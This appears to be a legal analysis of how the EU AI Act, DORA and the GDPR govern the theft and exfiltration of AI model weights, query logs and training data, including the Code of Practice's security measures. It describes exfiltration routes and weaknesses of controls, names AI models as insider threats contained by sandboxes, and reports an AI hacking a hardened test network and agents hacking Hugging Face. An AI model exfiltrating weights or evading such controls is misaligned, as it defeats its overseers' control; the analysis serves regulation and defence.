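# How the EU AI Act, DORA and the GDPR apply to stolen AI models and data leaving an organisation

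## What can be taken from an AI system, and which laws apply

Three European Union laws affect what an organisation must do to stop an AI model and the data around it from leaving its control. The AI Act regulates artificial intelligence as a product. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers the computer systems of banks, insurers and other financial firms, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about people. Stopping model theft is not the main purpose of any of these laws. A company that has lost a model, or fears losing one, therefore has to work out how terms such as "asset", "personal data" and "cybersecurity" apply to a very large file of numbers.

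### Weights, query logs and training data

A modern AI model consists of a fixed arithmetic procedure and a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine its output for a given input. Training adjusts the weights, often for months on thousands of chips, until the outputs are useful. Much of the procedure is public knowledge, so most of the model's value is in the weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable chips and software can run the model.

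A file of one trillion model weights, stored at two bytes each, is two terabytes. It fits on a portable drive and takes about four and a half hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection.

A company can change a stolen password or cancel a stolen card number, but it cannot disable stolen model weights, because the copy runs without any contact with the company. The controls the company built around the model, such as prompt filters, monitoring for misuse and the power to close an account, no longer apply to the copy, and the new holder can train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. A court can order a known person to delete a copy, but this does not affect copies that nobody has found. Meta faced this problem in March 2023, when someone posted the weights of its LLaMA language model on a public file-sharing network about a week after Meta had offered them to approved researchers,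 and they spread from there.

Query logs record the prompts people send to a model, its answers, and the related account and technical data (user, time, network address). The model can run without them. They are worth stealing because people type in sensitive information, such as symptoms, draft contracts and unreleased source code.

The AI Act defines training data as "data used for training an AI system through fitting its learnable parameters", according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the current Act. The learnable parameters are the weights, which the Act's list of definitions does not include. Training data can range from public web pages to a hospital's records or a bank's loan histories. "Model assets" is a working term, with no legal force, for the weights, logs, training data and code together.

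### How they leave

Security engineers use "egress" for any movement of data out of an organisation's systems and "exfiltration" for unauthorised egress, whether an intruder, an insider or the model itself causes it. There are six common routes.

- An intruder breaks into the company's network, or a supplier's, and copies the files.
- An insider with legitimate access, an engineer for instance, takes a copy to a competitor or a foreign government. A wall around the network does little against someone who works inside it.
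- Someone publishes the material by mistake, by leaving a storage folder open to the internet or uploading the wrong file to a public code repository.
- A customer sends the model a great many queries and uses the answers to copy its parameters or behaviour, which is model extraction. Training a second model on the answers is distillation, a routine technique that companies also use on their own models.
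- An employee pastes a client's file into an outside AI tool. The file then sits in another company's query logs.
- The organisation sends data to a supplier under contract, such as a cloud host. This is lawful if the organisation meets the conditions, but from then on the data are only as safe as the supplier.

Copying a model through queries differs from the other methods because no file leaves the organisation and because the owner was willing to sell each individual answer.

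### What each law protects

Article 1 of the AI Act aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, including democracy, the rule of law and the environment. It is concerned with harm that AI systems do to people. The European Commission's official overview page, *AI Act*, gives the example of someone applying for a job or public benefits who may have been treated unfairly and cannot find out the reason for an AI system's decision.

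To keep finance running, DORA requires financial firms to be able to withstand, respond to and recover from any disruption or threat to their information and communication technology (ICT), according to the EU's official summary, EUR-Lex's *Digital operational resilience for the financial sector*. The GDPR protects individuals' personal data, meaning any information about an identified or identifiable person.

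None of the three laws protects the owner's commercial interest in a model. Suppose a start-up trains a translation model on old, out-of-copyright books that contain no living person's data, and a rival steals the weights. The AI Act's security requirements do not cover the model, because it is too small to count among the most capable models and translating novels is not a high-risk use. DORA does not apply because the start-up is not a financial firm, and the GDPR does not apply because the theft involved no personal data. The start-up may have lost everything it had, but none of these laws required it to protect the weights or gives it a claim against the rival. It has to rely on trade secret law, copyright, its contracts and criminal law instead.

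DORA and the amended AI Act both protect business secrets by limiting how much of the authority's file a company under investigation may see when it contains other people's secrets. DORA comes closest to addressing theft directly, since its definition of a cyber-attack, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2025), includes an attempt to "steal" an asset. But DORA's purpose is to protect the firm's stability and its customers' data, regardless of the asset's market value.

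These laws place duties on whoever held the asset, so the victim of a theft can also be fined.

### Whom the laws bind, and what a breach can cost

The AI Act mainly binds providers and deployers. A provider develops a model or system, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its work. Providers based outside the EU fall under the Act once they offer a model there. Their duties depend on the category of model or system. The strictest security duty applies to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, which are the most capable general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model has this status if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out security measures that providers of these models can follow. High-risk AI systems, such as those that score individuals' creditworthiness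 or act as safety components in regulated products, must meet a separate cybersecurity requirement.

Article 2 excludes some activities from the Act, including research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market. Read literally, this exclusion means the Act does not yet apply to work on a new model in the weeks before release, when the model may be most tempting to a thief.

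The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models. National market surveillance authorities supervise most AI systems, although an amending law of July 2026, the AI Omnibus, gave the AI Office supervision of some. According to the law firm White & Case's briefing *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, these include certain systems from companies that also provide the underlying model. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Article 99 sets the same ceiling for most breaches of the high-risk rules, and €35 million or 7% for prohibited practices such as social scoring. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit under Article 99 is the lower of the two figures. The text of the AI Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council's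 *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), extends this to somewhat larger "small mid-cap" firms for breaches of the high-risk rules.

DORA covers a longer list of organisations. The Council of the EU's published text names twenty kinds of financial entity, from banks and insurers to crowdfunding platforms, as well as ICT third-party service providers, the outside companies that supply them with digital or data services. A company that sells a bank ongoing access to a model fits that last description. However, the main security duties fall on the financial firm rather than the provider, and the firm must pass them on by contract.

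The exception is a supplier that the three European Supervisory Authorities (for banking, for insurance and pensions, and for securities markets) designate as critical. According to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), they consider a provider's systemic importance, the functions it supports and how easily firms could replace it. They named 19 companies in November 2025, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reported on 3 December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were still not on the list. Officials at a Paris conference the day before expected specialist AI developers to qualify in future but gave no timetable.

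One of the three authorities acts as Lead Overseer for each designated supplier and can inspect it, demand information and recommend security measures. A supplier that withholds information, obstructs an inspection or fails to report on follow-up faces a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for at most six months, which adds up to about half a percent of a year's turnover. Rejecting a security recommendation does not trigger the penalty, but national supervisors can respond, as a last resort, by ordering financial firms to suspend their use of the service or end the contract.

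DORA sets no maximum fine for the financial firms themselves. National supervisors enforce it, together with the European Central Bank for the largest banks. Article 50 only requires each member state to provide penalties that are "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", so the maximum fines vary widely. *DORA Penalty Regimes* (November 2025), a comparison by the law firm DLA Piper, lists a ceiling of €5 million in Germany and €20 million or 10% of annual turnover, whichever is higher, in Italy. A bank with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore be fined up to €5 million in Germany and up to €200 million in Italy for the same failure. The Czech ceiling is about €2 million, and France had not yet set one. Individual managers can also be liable, for up to €100,000 in Finland and up to €5 million in Germany.

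The GDPR applies in every sector. It binds controllers, who decide why and how to use personal data, and processors, who handle the data on a controller's behalf. It also covers companies outside the EU that offer goods or services to people in the Union or monitor their behaviour there. National data protection authorities enforce it, and individuals can sue for compensation. Article 83 sets two tiers of fines, each with a maximum of a fixed sum or a share of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The lower tier, up to €10 million or 2%, covers breaches of the specific duty to secure data. The upper tier, up to €20 million or 4%, covers unlawful transfers abroad and breaches of the basic principles. Confidentiality is one of those principles, so a regulator may have grounds to fine a serious leak under the upper tier.

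The laws can apply together. If a bank loses logs containing customers' questions about their mortgages, the loss concerns both its financial supervisor and the data protection authority. Complying with the AI Act is no defence under the GDPR, which Article 2 of the AI Act leaves unchanged apart from narrow exceptions.

### Dates, and the AI Omnibus

The EU has already changed the AI Act's timetable once. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments to EU digital law, then split off the part on AI so that it could pass quickly. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026 and the Council followed on 29 June. They signed the law on 8 July, and it entered into force on 27 July as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, six days before the main high-risk duties would have started. According to the recitals, the timetable changed because the technical standards and the national bodies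 that would assess compliance were behind schedule. The rest of the package, usually called the Digital Omnibus, would amend the GDPR among other laws and was still under negotiation when White & Case described it.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 25 May 2018 | GDPR |
| 17 January 2025 | DORA |
| 2 August 2025 | AI Act duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce those duties, including fines |
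| 2 August 2027 | The same duties for general-purpose models already on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act duties for high-risk uses such as credit scoring and recruitment (previously 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act duties for high-risk systems in regulated products such as medical devices (previously 2 August 2027) |

The cybersecurity requirement for high-risk systems has been postponed, but the duties for general-purpose models have not. High-risk systems already in service when the high-risk rules start to apply are permanently exempt unless their design changes significantly. This exemption would cover a credit-scoring system that a bank puts into service in November 2027. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

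### Which law covers which asset

In the grid below, "clear" means a party covered by the law must protect the asset and has little room to argue otherwise. "Conditional" means the duty depends on another fact about the asset or its holder. "Unclear" means the text supports more than one reading. DORA's entry for weights is conditional partly because a financial firm that only rents access to a model has no weights to lose.

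| | AI Act | DORA | GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Conditional: an express duty exists only for general-purpose models with systemic risk | Conditional: the financial firm must hold the weights, and they must count as one of its assets | Unclear: it turns on whether weights can be personal data |
| Query logs | Unclear: high-risk systems must keep logs, but no rule plainly requires anyone to keep them secret | Clear: a financial firm must keep the data in its systems confidential | Clear for logs that point to a user, as account records do |
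| Training data | Unclear: the rules for high-risk systems deal with quality and tampering, and do not mention copying | Clear, on the same ground as logs | Conditional: the data must relate to identifiable people |

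## What counts as adequate security for the most capable models

The AI Act's strictest security duty applies to providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. Article 55(1)(d) requires them to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure, meaning the machines and buildings that hold it (European Union, *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, 2024). The Act does not define "adequate", and the one-line provision does not mention weights or theft.

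Recital 115 of the EU AI Act, one of the numbered explanatory paragraphs before the articles, lists the dangers a provider should consider, which are accidental leakage, unauthorised release, circumvention of safety measures, cyberattacks, unauthorised access and model theft. It also mentions securing weights, algorithms, servers and data sets through access controls and similar measures. A company that needs more detail has to turn to the Code of Practice.

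### What each text is worth in law

An article of an EU regulation is binding law, and the Commission can fine a provider of a general-purpose model for breaching one. Recitals explain why the legislators wrote the articles. Courts use them to interpret unclear wording, but the EU's Court of Justice held in 1998, in the *Nilsson* case, that a recital has no binding force and cannot justify departing from an article. The Commission therefore cannot fine a company for ignoring recital 115, but when it seeks to fine one for inadequate protection under Article 55, it can cite the recital to argue that security designed without theft in mind is inadequate.

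The Code is not binding by itself. Independent experts appointed by the Commission drafted it, and Article 55(2) allows providers to rely on it to demonstrate compliance until a European harmonised standard (a technical standard that EU standards bodies write at the Commission's request) is published. Article 55(2) grants a presumption of conformity, meaning that regulators will assume a company complies with the law, only to companies that follow harmonised standards. Under the objectives of the EU AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025), adherence to the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, therefore overstates the reward for signing when it describes it as a "presumption of conformity". A signatory could follow every measure and still lose a case, although the Commission would find it awkward to act against a company that had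 followed a document the Commission commissioned.

A company that has not signed the Code must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. It can design its own security, but it has to explain why the design is good enough. The Code is still likely to be the standard in practice. According to *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, a report from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, the Code also informs the Commission's assessment of non-signatories' alternatives.

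As of September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 companies as signatories of the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, the one that deals with theft. Euronews (2025) reported that Meta refused to sign because it said the Code restricts innovation. Chinese developers are not on the list either. The security commitments may never apply to most of the 21, because the experts who drafted them assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have models in the systemic-risk category. The same experts warned that the threshold of 10^25 operations could cover hundreds of models within a few years.

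### Commitment 6, from goal to report

In Commitment 6 of the *Safety & Security Chapter* (the Future of Life Institute's copy of the official text), signatories undertake to protect their models and physical infrastructure well enough that the systemic risks from unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft are "acceptable". These risks include help with biological or chemical weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, mass manipulation and loss of human control over a model.

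The Code bases the security a model needs on the danger it poses to the public, in keeping with the purpose of the Act. A very profitable model that would not help anyone build weapons or hack systems may need less protection than an unprofitable model that would. A theft does not prove a breach, because a company with strong security can comply and still lose its weights to an exceptional attacker. A company that keeps its weights unencrypted on a shared drive can be in breach even if nobody has accessed them.

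Under Measure 6.1, a signatory first writes a Security Goal specifying the attackers it intends to withstand. The goal must cover non-state outside attackers, insiders, and "other expected threat actors". It must also take account of the current and expected capabilities of the signatory's models. The measure introduces the list of attackers with "including", which the Code's glossary defines as introducing a minimum, so a signatory cannot leave out outside criminals or its own staff.

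Measure 6.2 then requires security that meets the goal. Appendix 4 lists the standard measures, but a company must do more if its goal requires it. This gives companies an odd incentive to set a weaker goal. A company that names foreign intelligence services in its Security Goal has promised to stop them, while a rival that decides it does not "expect" such attackers has promised much less, yet both can say that they meet their goals. The AI Office can challenge an unrealistic goal, but that challenge has to succeed before it can hold the company to a stricter one.

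Each entry in the first five parts of the appendix pairs an objective with a method, and a company may use a different method if it achieves the same objective. For example, a company could keep its encryption keys in a different kind of secure hardware from the kind the appendix lists, but it would still have to protect the keys.

Companies may also add security in stages as a model becomes more capable. A model in its first week of training is worth little to a thief, and the full set of controls would slow the engineers down. But training runs save intermediate copies, called checkpoints, and the last few are nearly as capable as the finished model. A company that waits for the final test results before it tightens security leaves those copies exposed.

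The company sends the AI Office a Model Report by the time the model reaches the market. If it sends an interim version by then, it has up to 15 more business days to send the full report. The report must describe the Security Goal, the measures, how they meet the goal, and the reason for every substitution. The public gets at most a summary, from which the company can remove details that would help an attacker.

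### What the measures in Appendix 4 prevent

The appendix begins with precautions that any careful company would take: multi-factor login, phishing filters, rules on portable drives, and prompt software updates. The parts specific to AI concern the model's parameters.

A company must keep a secure internal registry of every device and location where it stores model weights. Engineers copy weights to test servers, evaluation machines and backups, and the company cannot guard or delete a copy it has lost track of. Access controls on the listed devices must also raise an alert when someone copies weights to a machine the company does not manage, such as a personal laptop. The alert is meant to catch insiders, such as an engineer taking weights out on a portable drive, and it helps only if somebody reacts within the few hours that copying takes.

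Encryption makes a stolen disk or an intercepted transfer useless to anyone without the key. A 256-bit key has 2^256 possible values, roughly a 1 followed by 77 zeros. That is too many to guess, so an attacker would try to steal the key instead. The appendix therefore calls for storing keys on a Trusted Platform Module, a chip that can use a key without revealing it.

Encryption doesn't fully protect the weights, however, because a computer normally has to decrypt them before it can run the model, and whoever controls the machine at that moment can read them. Appendix 4 reduces this risk in two ways. The company should decrypt weights only into memory that empties when the power goes off, so that no readable copy stays on a disk. It should also use confidential computing "as appropriate". With this technique, the processor holds the weights in a protected region, and the machine's administrator,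 or a hacker who has taken over the rest of the machine, sees only scrambled data. Before releasing the key, the company's systems check a signed statement from the chip about the software it is running, a step called attestation. "As appropriate" leaves a company room to argue that the technique is impractical for its largest systems.

Output rate limits cap how fast data can leave through any software that has access to the weights. A server limited to 100 kilobytes a second can still send dozens of pages of text every second, but the two-terabyte file from the previous section would take about 230 days to leave instead of a few hours. An attacker who controls a hundred such servers could finish in a little over two days, so a cap on each machine offers little protection without one on the whole site. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had begun to restrict the flow of data out of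 the computing environments that hold its weights. Rate limits are less effective against someone who collects the model's answers to train a rival.

The Code defines insider threats unusually broadly, to include senior managers, disgruntled employees, industrial spies, accidental leaks, and AI models themselves. The appendix's measures for human insiders include background checks on employees and contractors who could get access to unreleased parameters, training in recognising threats, and periodic integrity tests. The company is also to limit how many people can reach the weights without going through a restricted interface. The appendix lists sandboxes, which are closed environments such as virtual machines, as a measure against models. Many current models write and run code, and a sandbox is meant to stop that code from reaching the storage that holds the model's own weights or sending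 the weights anywhere.

The objective for outside testing is independent validation "if internal expertise is inadequate", so a company confident in its own security team can argue that it does not need regular external reviews. The appendix separately lists frequent red-teaming (staged attacks by friendly hackers), rewards for outsiders who report flaws, software that detects intruders, and a team to respond to them.

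Nearly all of the specific protections are for model parameters, but Recital 115 also mentions algorithms and data sets. A competitor who steals a company's training methods may be able to build an equivalent model without obtaining the parameters. For these other assets, a signatory has little guidance beyond the general precautions.

### The attacker the Code assumes

The level of security required depends on the attacker. The glossary describes an outside, non-state attacker as an operation roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals spending several months and up to €1 million. Such an attacker already has major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no access to the target.

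The definition comes almost word for word from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND. RAND sorted attackers into five categories of "operational capacity" and defined a security level for each. A system at Security Level 3 (SL3) can probably stop attackers in the third category and below.

| RAND category (2024) | Approximate size of the operation | Level meant to stop it |
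|---|---|---|
| Amateur attempts | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| Professional opportunistic efforts | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million | SL3 |
| Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | SL4 |
| Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | SL5 |

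The Code describes the same attacker as RAND's third category, but with amounts in euros instead of dollars. However, the final Code does not name a security level, and it cites RAND's report only as an example of guidance that a company might follow. Earlier drafts seem to have been firmer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, based a model safety framework on the Code's third draft, and that framework called for security meeting "at least RAND SL3". The version that METR (2025) published after the final Code describes protection against threat actors instead.

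The Code's minimum does not cover the two highest categories of attacker, which are essentially states. A leading developer would struggle to argue that no intelligence service is an "expected" attacker, but the Code does not specify how large a state attacker to plan for, so the company decides. Martino Lena (2026) makes a similar but broader complaint in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that providers' own criteria still partly determine what counts as compliance under the EU regime.

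A second problem with the baseline is that it measures an attack in people, months and money. On 1 December 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute reported a test in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra compromised Zero Energy, the institute's hardest simulated company network, in every completed run without human help. The network had stronger security controls than the institute's earlier simulation, and its designers had not planted a way in. The median run cost $168. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), there were 12 runs, and the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded.

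The test does not show that $168 is enough to steal weights from an AI company, because the conditions favoured the model. A setup error gave it more access at the start than the testers intended, while the Code's attacker begins with none. The simulation also had no intruder detection or security team responding to alerts, both of which Appendix 4 requires. Finally, OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off, and a criminal using the public version of the model would have to get past them.

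AI hacking tools make the figures in the glossary look dated. A budget of €1 million would pay for roughly 6,000 runs at the median price, and ten professionals with such a tool are a different threat from the ten RAND had in mind in 2024. On the better reading of the Code, a company that has built a model able to break into hardened networks must plan for an attacker who has something similar. The definition could also be read as fixing an amount of human effort, with the tools of the time, but the recitals call for an interpretation that keeps the Code "future-proof", and Measure 6.1 requires a company to consider the capabilities of its own models. The people most likely to have such a model without safeguards are the company's own staff and anyone who has already stolen a copy. Once open models catch up, anyone could have one.

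### When a stronger model is free to download

Open models also determine how long Commitment 6 lasts, because it does not apply to a model whose capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that anyone can download. If a stronger model is freely available, a criminal gains little by stealing the weaker one, and the theft hardly makes the public less safe.

The best downloadable models trail the best closed ones by months, so Commitment 6 can cover a finished model for only a short time. Suppose a company finishes training a model in January and starts selling it in March, and another developer publishes the weights of a stronger one in September. Commitment 6 covers the company's finished model for eight months. The company may sell the model for another year and will want to keep the weights secret throughout, but after September it does so for commercial reasons.

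"Inferior" is hard to apply because a model can be weaker than another in some areas and stronger in others. A closed model might be worse than an open rival at programming but better at biology. An overall score could exempt it, even though a thief interested in pathogens would still gain from stealing it. Elsewhere, the Code counts a model as "similarly safe" to another only if it scores no higher on both tests of general ability and tests specific to each risk, but Commitment 6 contains no such requirement. Since the Code's recitals call for reading every commitment in the light of systemic risk, the safer view is that a model is exempt only if the open one matches or beats it in every capability that could cause serious harm.

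The glossary defines "model" in these comparisons as a single version. A company therefore cannot combine one open model's programming skill with another's chemistry knowledge and claim that "open models" have overtaken its own. It also has to compare the version it holds, so an internal version without safety training, which answers dangerous questions that the public version refuses, needs its own comparison.

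The exemption from Commitment 6 depends on whether the parameters are "publicly available for download", and the wording does not require the owner's consent. If someone stole the strongest model in the world and posted it online, as happened on a smaller scale with Meta's LLaMA in 2023, then on a literal reading every weaker model would lose the protection of Commitment 6 that day. The duty to protect the stolen model would also end, because it lasts only until the parameters are "made publicly available for download or securely deleted". This makes some sense as a matter of risk, because the harm has already happened, but it lets one company's failure lower the standard for the rest.

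The exemption appears only in the Code, not in Article 55(1)(d). A voluntary code cannot override an article, so the provider of an exempt model with systemic risk must still protect it adequately. The provider can argue that a low level of protection is adequate when a stronger model is free to download, but not that no protection is required.

### What "unreleased" means

The most demanding parts of Appendix 4, including the registry, the encryption and the interface controls, apply to "unreleased" parameters. The glossary does not define the word, so it is unclear whether these parts apply to a model like GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI sells access to but does not let customers download.

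The text supports reading "unreleased" as "not publicly downloadable", which would keep the strictest protections in place for as long as the company keeps the weights to itself. The narrower reading, "belonging to a model that is not yet on the market", would end those protections at launch, just as the model becomes well known. The commitment runs until the parameters are downloadable or deleted, which would make little sense if its main measures expired at launch. The appendix also uses "unreleased" to describe the parameters, and a company that rents out access to a model has released a service without releasing any parameters. A signatory that relied on the narrower reading would be taking a considerable risk.

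The broader meaning of "unreleased", which covers any weights the public cannot download, also causes problems. Suppose a developer installs a model on the servers of a hospital that cannot send patient records to an outside cloud. The weights are still unreleased, so the developer's registry must list the hospital's machines, and the developer must ensure encryption, access alerts and physical security in a building it does not control. It can do this only by contract or with hardware that prevents the hospital from reading the weights.

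If a company publishes one version of a model, for example with dangerous knowledge removed, and keeps the complete version internal, the complete version's parameters are still unreleased, so the company has to keep their registry and encryption in place.

### Models stolen before launch, or never sold

Article 2 of the Act excludes work on a model before it reaches the market, and the Act defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market. A theft a week before launch therefore appears to fall outside Article 55.

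There is a serious argument that the Act also applies to models still in development. Article 55(1)(b) requires providers to assess risks from the "development" of a model as well as its sale and use, which would be strange if development fell outside the Act altogether. Recital 114 refers to testing before a model's first placing on the market, and recital 115 to protection "along the entire model lifecycle". But recital 115 qualifies that phrase with "if appropriate", and a recital cannot override Article 2. The lifecycle wording also does not appear in Article 55(1)(d).

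Recital 97 of the AI Act can be read either way on whether the Act's obligations cover models that a company uses only internally. It treats a model as being on the market when the provider builds it into its own product, with an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The Commission could quote the next passage, which says that models with systemic risk should "always" be subject to the relevant obligations. A lab that keeps its best model for its own researchers could quote the exclusion a few words later, for models used solely for research, development and prototyping before launch.

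The answer is much clearer for signatories, because the Code applies throughout a model's lifecycle, expressly including development before the model goes on sale. The glossary in the Future of Life Institute's copy defines "use" as use "by the Signatory or other actors", so internal use counts. It also treats the different versions of a model as one model when assessing risk, in particular the most advanced versions and those with few or no safeguards. An internal version of a commercial model with its safeguards removed is therefore covered.

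| Situation | Signatory of the Code | Non-signatory |
|---|---|---|
| Thief copies a finished model a week before launch | Covered by Commitment 6 | Probably outside Article 55 at the time of the theft |
| Company sells one version and keeps a version without safeguards | Covered, as a version of the same model | Probably covered, since the model is on the market |
| Company uses a model only for its own research and never sells it | Covered by the Code's wording, though the Act may not support a fine | Unclear, and probably outside |

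The Commission enforces the Act, and a breach of the Code counts as evidence that a company has breached the Act. If Article 55 does not cover unreleased models, a signatory that neglected to secure one has broken a public commitment but may not face a fine. If the company later launches the model, Article 55 clearly applies from that day, and the Model Report must justify why the remaining risks are acceptable when someone outside the company already has a copy. The Code also sets a five-day deadline for reporting stolen weights.

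### What companies disclose, and what the AI Office has done

Developers say little in public about how they guard their weights, and the Code lets them keep the details out of their published summaries. Daws (2026) reports in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI set out how its safety, security and transparency work matches the Code on 31 July 2026, two days before the Commission could begin to enforce the rules. The Future of Life Institute (2025) listed Anthropic's stated practice alongside Commitment 6 and recorded that the company had deployed Claude Sonnet 4.5 under ASL-3, one of the levels in Anthropic's own safety policy. An outsider can learn from statements like these which framework a company follows, but cannot judge from them whether the company could keep out ten professionals with €1 million.

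According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, with additional questions about Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the questions were above all about how companies prevent humans or AI from stealing the model (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). She did not name the recipients, and said that the Commission had left out some providers because it was already in close contact with them. A company that ignores a request can expect another, and then a fine for failing to reply. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or require specific changes.

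In November the Commission contacted OpenAI and Anthropic again. Both had been involved in widely reported safety incidents. In one, OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their security and safety practices in response.

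These questions are still open, and checking the answers will take staff. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the enforcement powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The experts who drafted the Safety and Security chapter had called for 100 in the Office's AI safety unit alone. In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, three civil-society groups make a related complaint that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations. Security is hard to verify because a description of an encryption system tells an inspector little about whether an intruder could get round it. The Office has opened a channel for whistleblowers, and its best source may be an engineer who knows that the registry of copies is out of date.

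## Whether the security rules for high-risk systems cover theft

Most AI models are far too small for Article 55 to apply. The AI Act's other cybersecurity requirement is Article 15, which covers high-risk AI systems such as credit scorers and starts to apply in December 2027. It requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Its fifth paragraph, which details the cybersecurity requirement, does not mention theft, and legal writers disagree about whether a provider that fails to stop someone copying its model violates it. No court has ruled on the question because the requirement does not yet apply.

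### The wording of Article 15(5)

The first of the paragraph's three parts, as worded on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires systems to withstand "unauthorised third parties" who exploit a vulnerability in order to "alter their use, outputs or performance". Someone who copies a bank's credit-scoring model alters none of these things, since the bank's own copy still gives the same scores. The wording also fits insiders badly, because an employee is hardly a third party, and an engineer who copies files she has permission to open has not exploited a vulnerability.

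The second part of Article 15(5) says that technical solutions must be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", but it doesn't mention organisational measures. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) points out that the preceding paragraph of the Act, on accidental faults, requires both. The paper says it is unclear whether cybersecurity implicitly includes organisational measures. The usual defences against a dishonest employee, such as background checks and limits on who may open the weights, are organisational measures, so they have no firm basis in Article 15(5).

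The third part lists attacks that the provider must address "where appropriate". They include data poisoning (tampering with training data), model poisoning (tampering with ready-made components used in training) and adversarial examples (inputs designed to make the model err). The list ends with "confidentiality attacks or model flaws", but defines neither. Nolte and colleagues say that in machine-learning research, a confidentiality attack is an attempt to extract information about the training data or the model itself. The Commission's summary on the same page, which is not legally binding, uses "confidentiality breaches", a wider term because a breach can happen by accident.

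### The case that theft is covered

If the first part of the paragraph limited everything after it, "confidentiality attacks" would have almost no meaning, because extracting information from a model normally leaves its outputs unchanged. Courts prefer readings that give every word some effect. The phrase was also added deliberately during the negotiations, as the Commission's 2021 proposal listed only data poisoning, adversarial examples and model flaws.

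Recital 76 partly supports the view that the rules cover theft. In the copy on artificialintelligenceact.eu, it describes cybersecurity as resilience against attempts to alter a system or "compromise their security properties". Security engineers normally list these properties as confidentiality, integrity and availability. The recital also calls trained models "AI specific assets" and says providers should consider the underlying computer infrastructure, which is where a thief would find the weights. However, it describes these assets as things attackers can "leverage" against a system, so it treats a trained model more as a means of attack than as something to steal.

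The practical argument for covering theft is that stolen weights make later attacks easier. A fraudster who can only submit loan applications learns one result at a time, and a long series of odd applications may attract attention. With a copy of the model, he can calculate how far each change in an application would move the score, test millions of combinations on his own computer, and submit the one that works. Submitting it is an attempt to alter the system's outputs, which the first part of Article 15(5) plainly covers. A copy also makes it easier to test whether a particular person's record was in the training data, an attack called membership inference, which recital 76 mentions.

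### The case that it is not

*Regulating AI Agents*, a legal analysis from March 2026, takes the opposite view. It contrasts the rules for the most capable models, which protect the model itself, with Article 15, which it reads as dealing with how a system behaves under interference "rather than around preventing theft or copying". The Act's wording supports this reading. The legislators expressly mentioned model theft in recital 115, on the most capable models, so they could have done the same in recital 76 but did not.

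The Act's purpose supports the same reading. Slides from the AI Office (2025) describe the Act as "horizontal product safety legislation", and product safety law does little to protect manufacturers from competitors. If a rival steals a CV-screening model and sells a cheaper version, the original system is no more dangerous to job applicants than before.

A narrower objection concerns the phrase "AI specific vulnerabilities", which introduces the list of attacks. Nolte and colleagues propose that a vulnerability is AI-specific if it would disappear when the provider replaced the AI model with one that follows rules written by people. A stolen administrator password fails this test, because the thief could use it to copy a hand-written table of credit rules just as easily. On this view, the list covers attacks that exploit how the model works, and ordinary theft from the server falls under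 the general duty of "cybersecurity" in Article 15(1), if Article 15 covers it at all.

### What scholars, the Commission's researchers and the draft standard support

Nolte and colleagues read Article 15(5) as covering the theft of sensitive information, such as model weights. But they say that how much security is appropriate depends only on the risks named in the Act's aims, which are risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A provider would therefore have to protect its weights according to the harm a theft could do to people, and could ignore its own lost sales.

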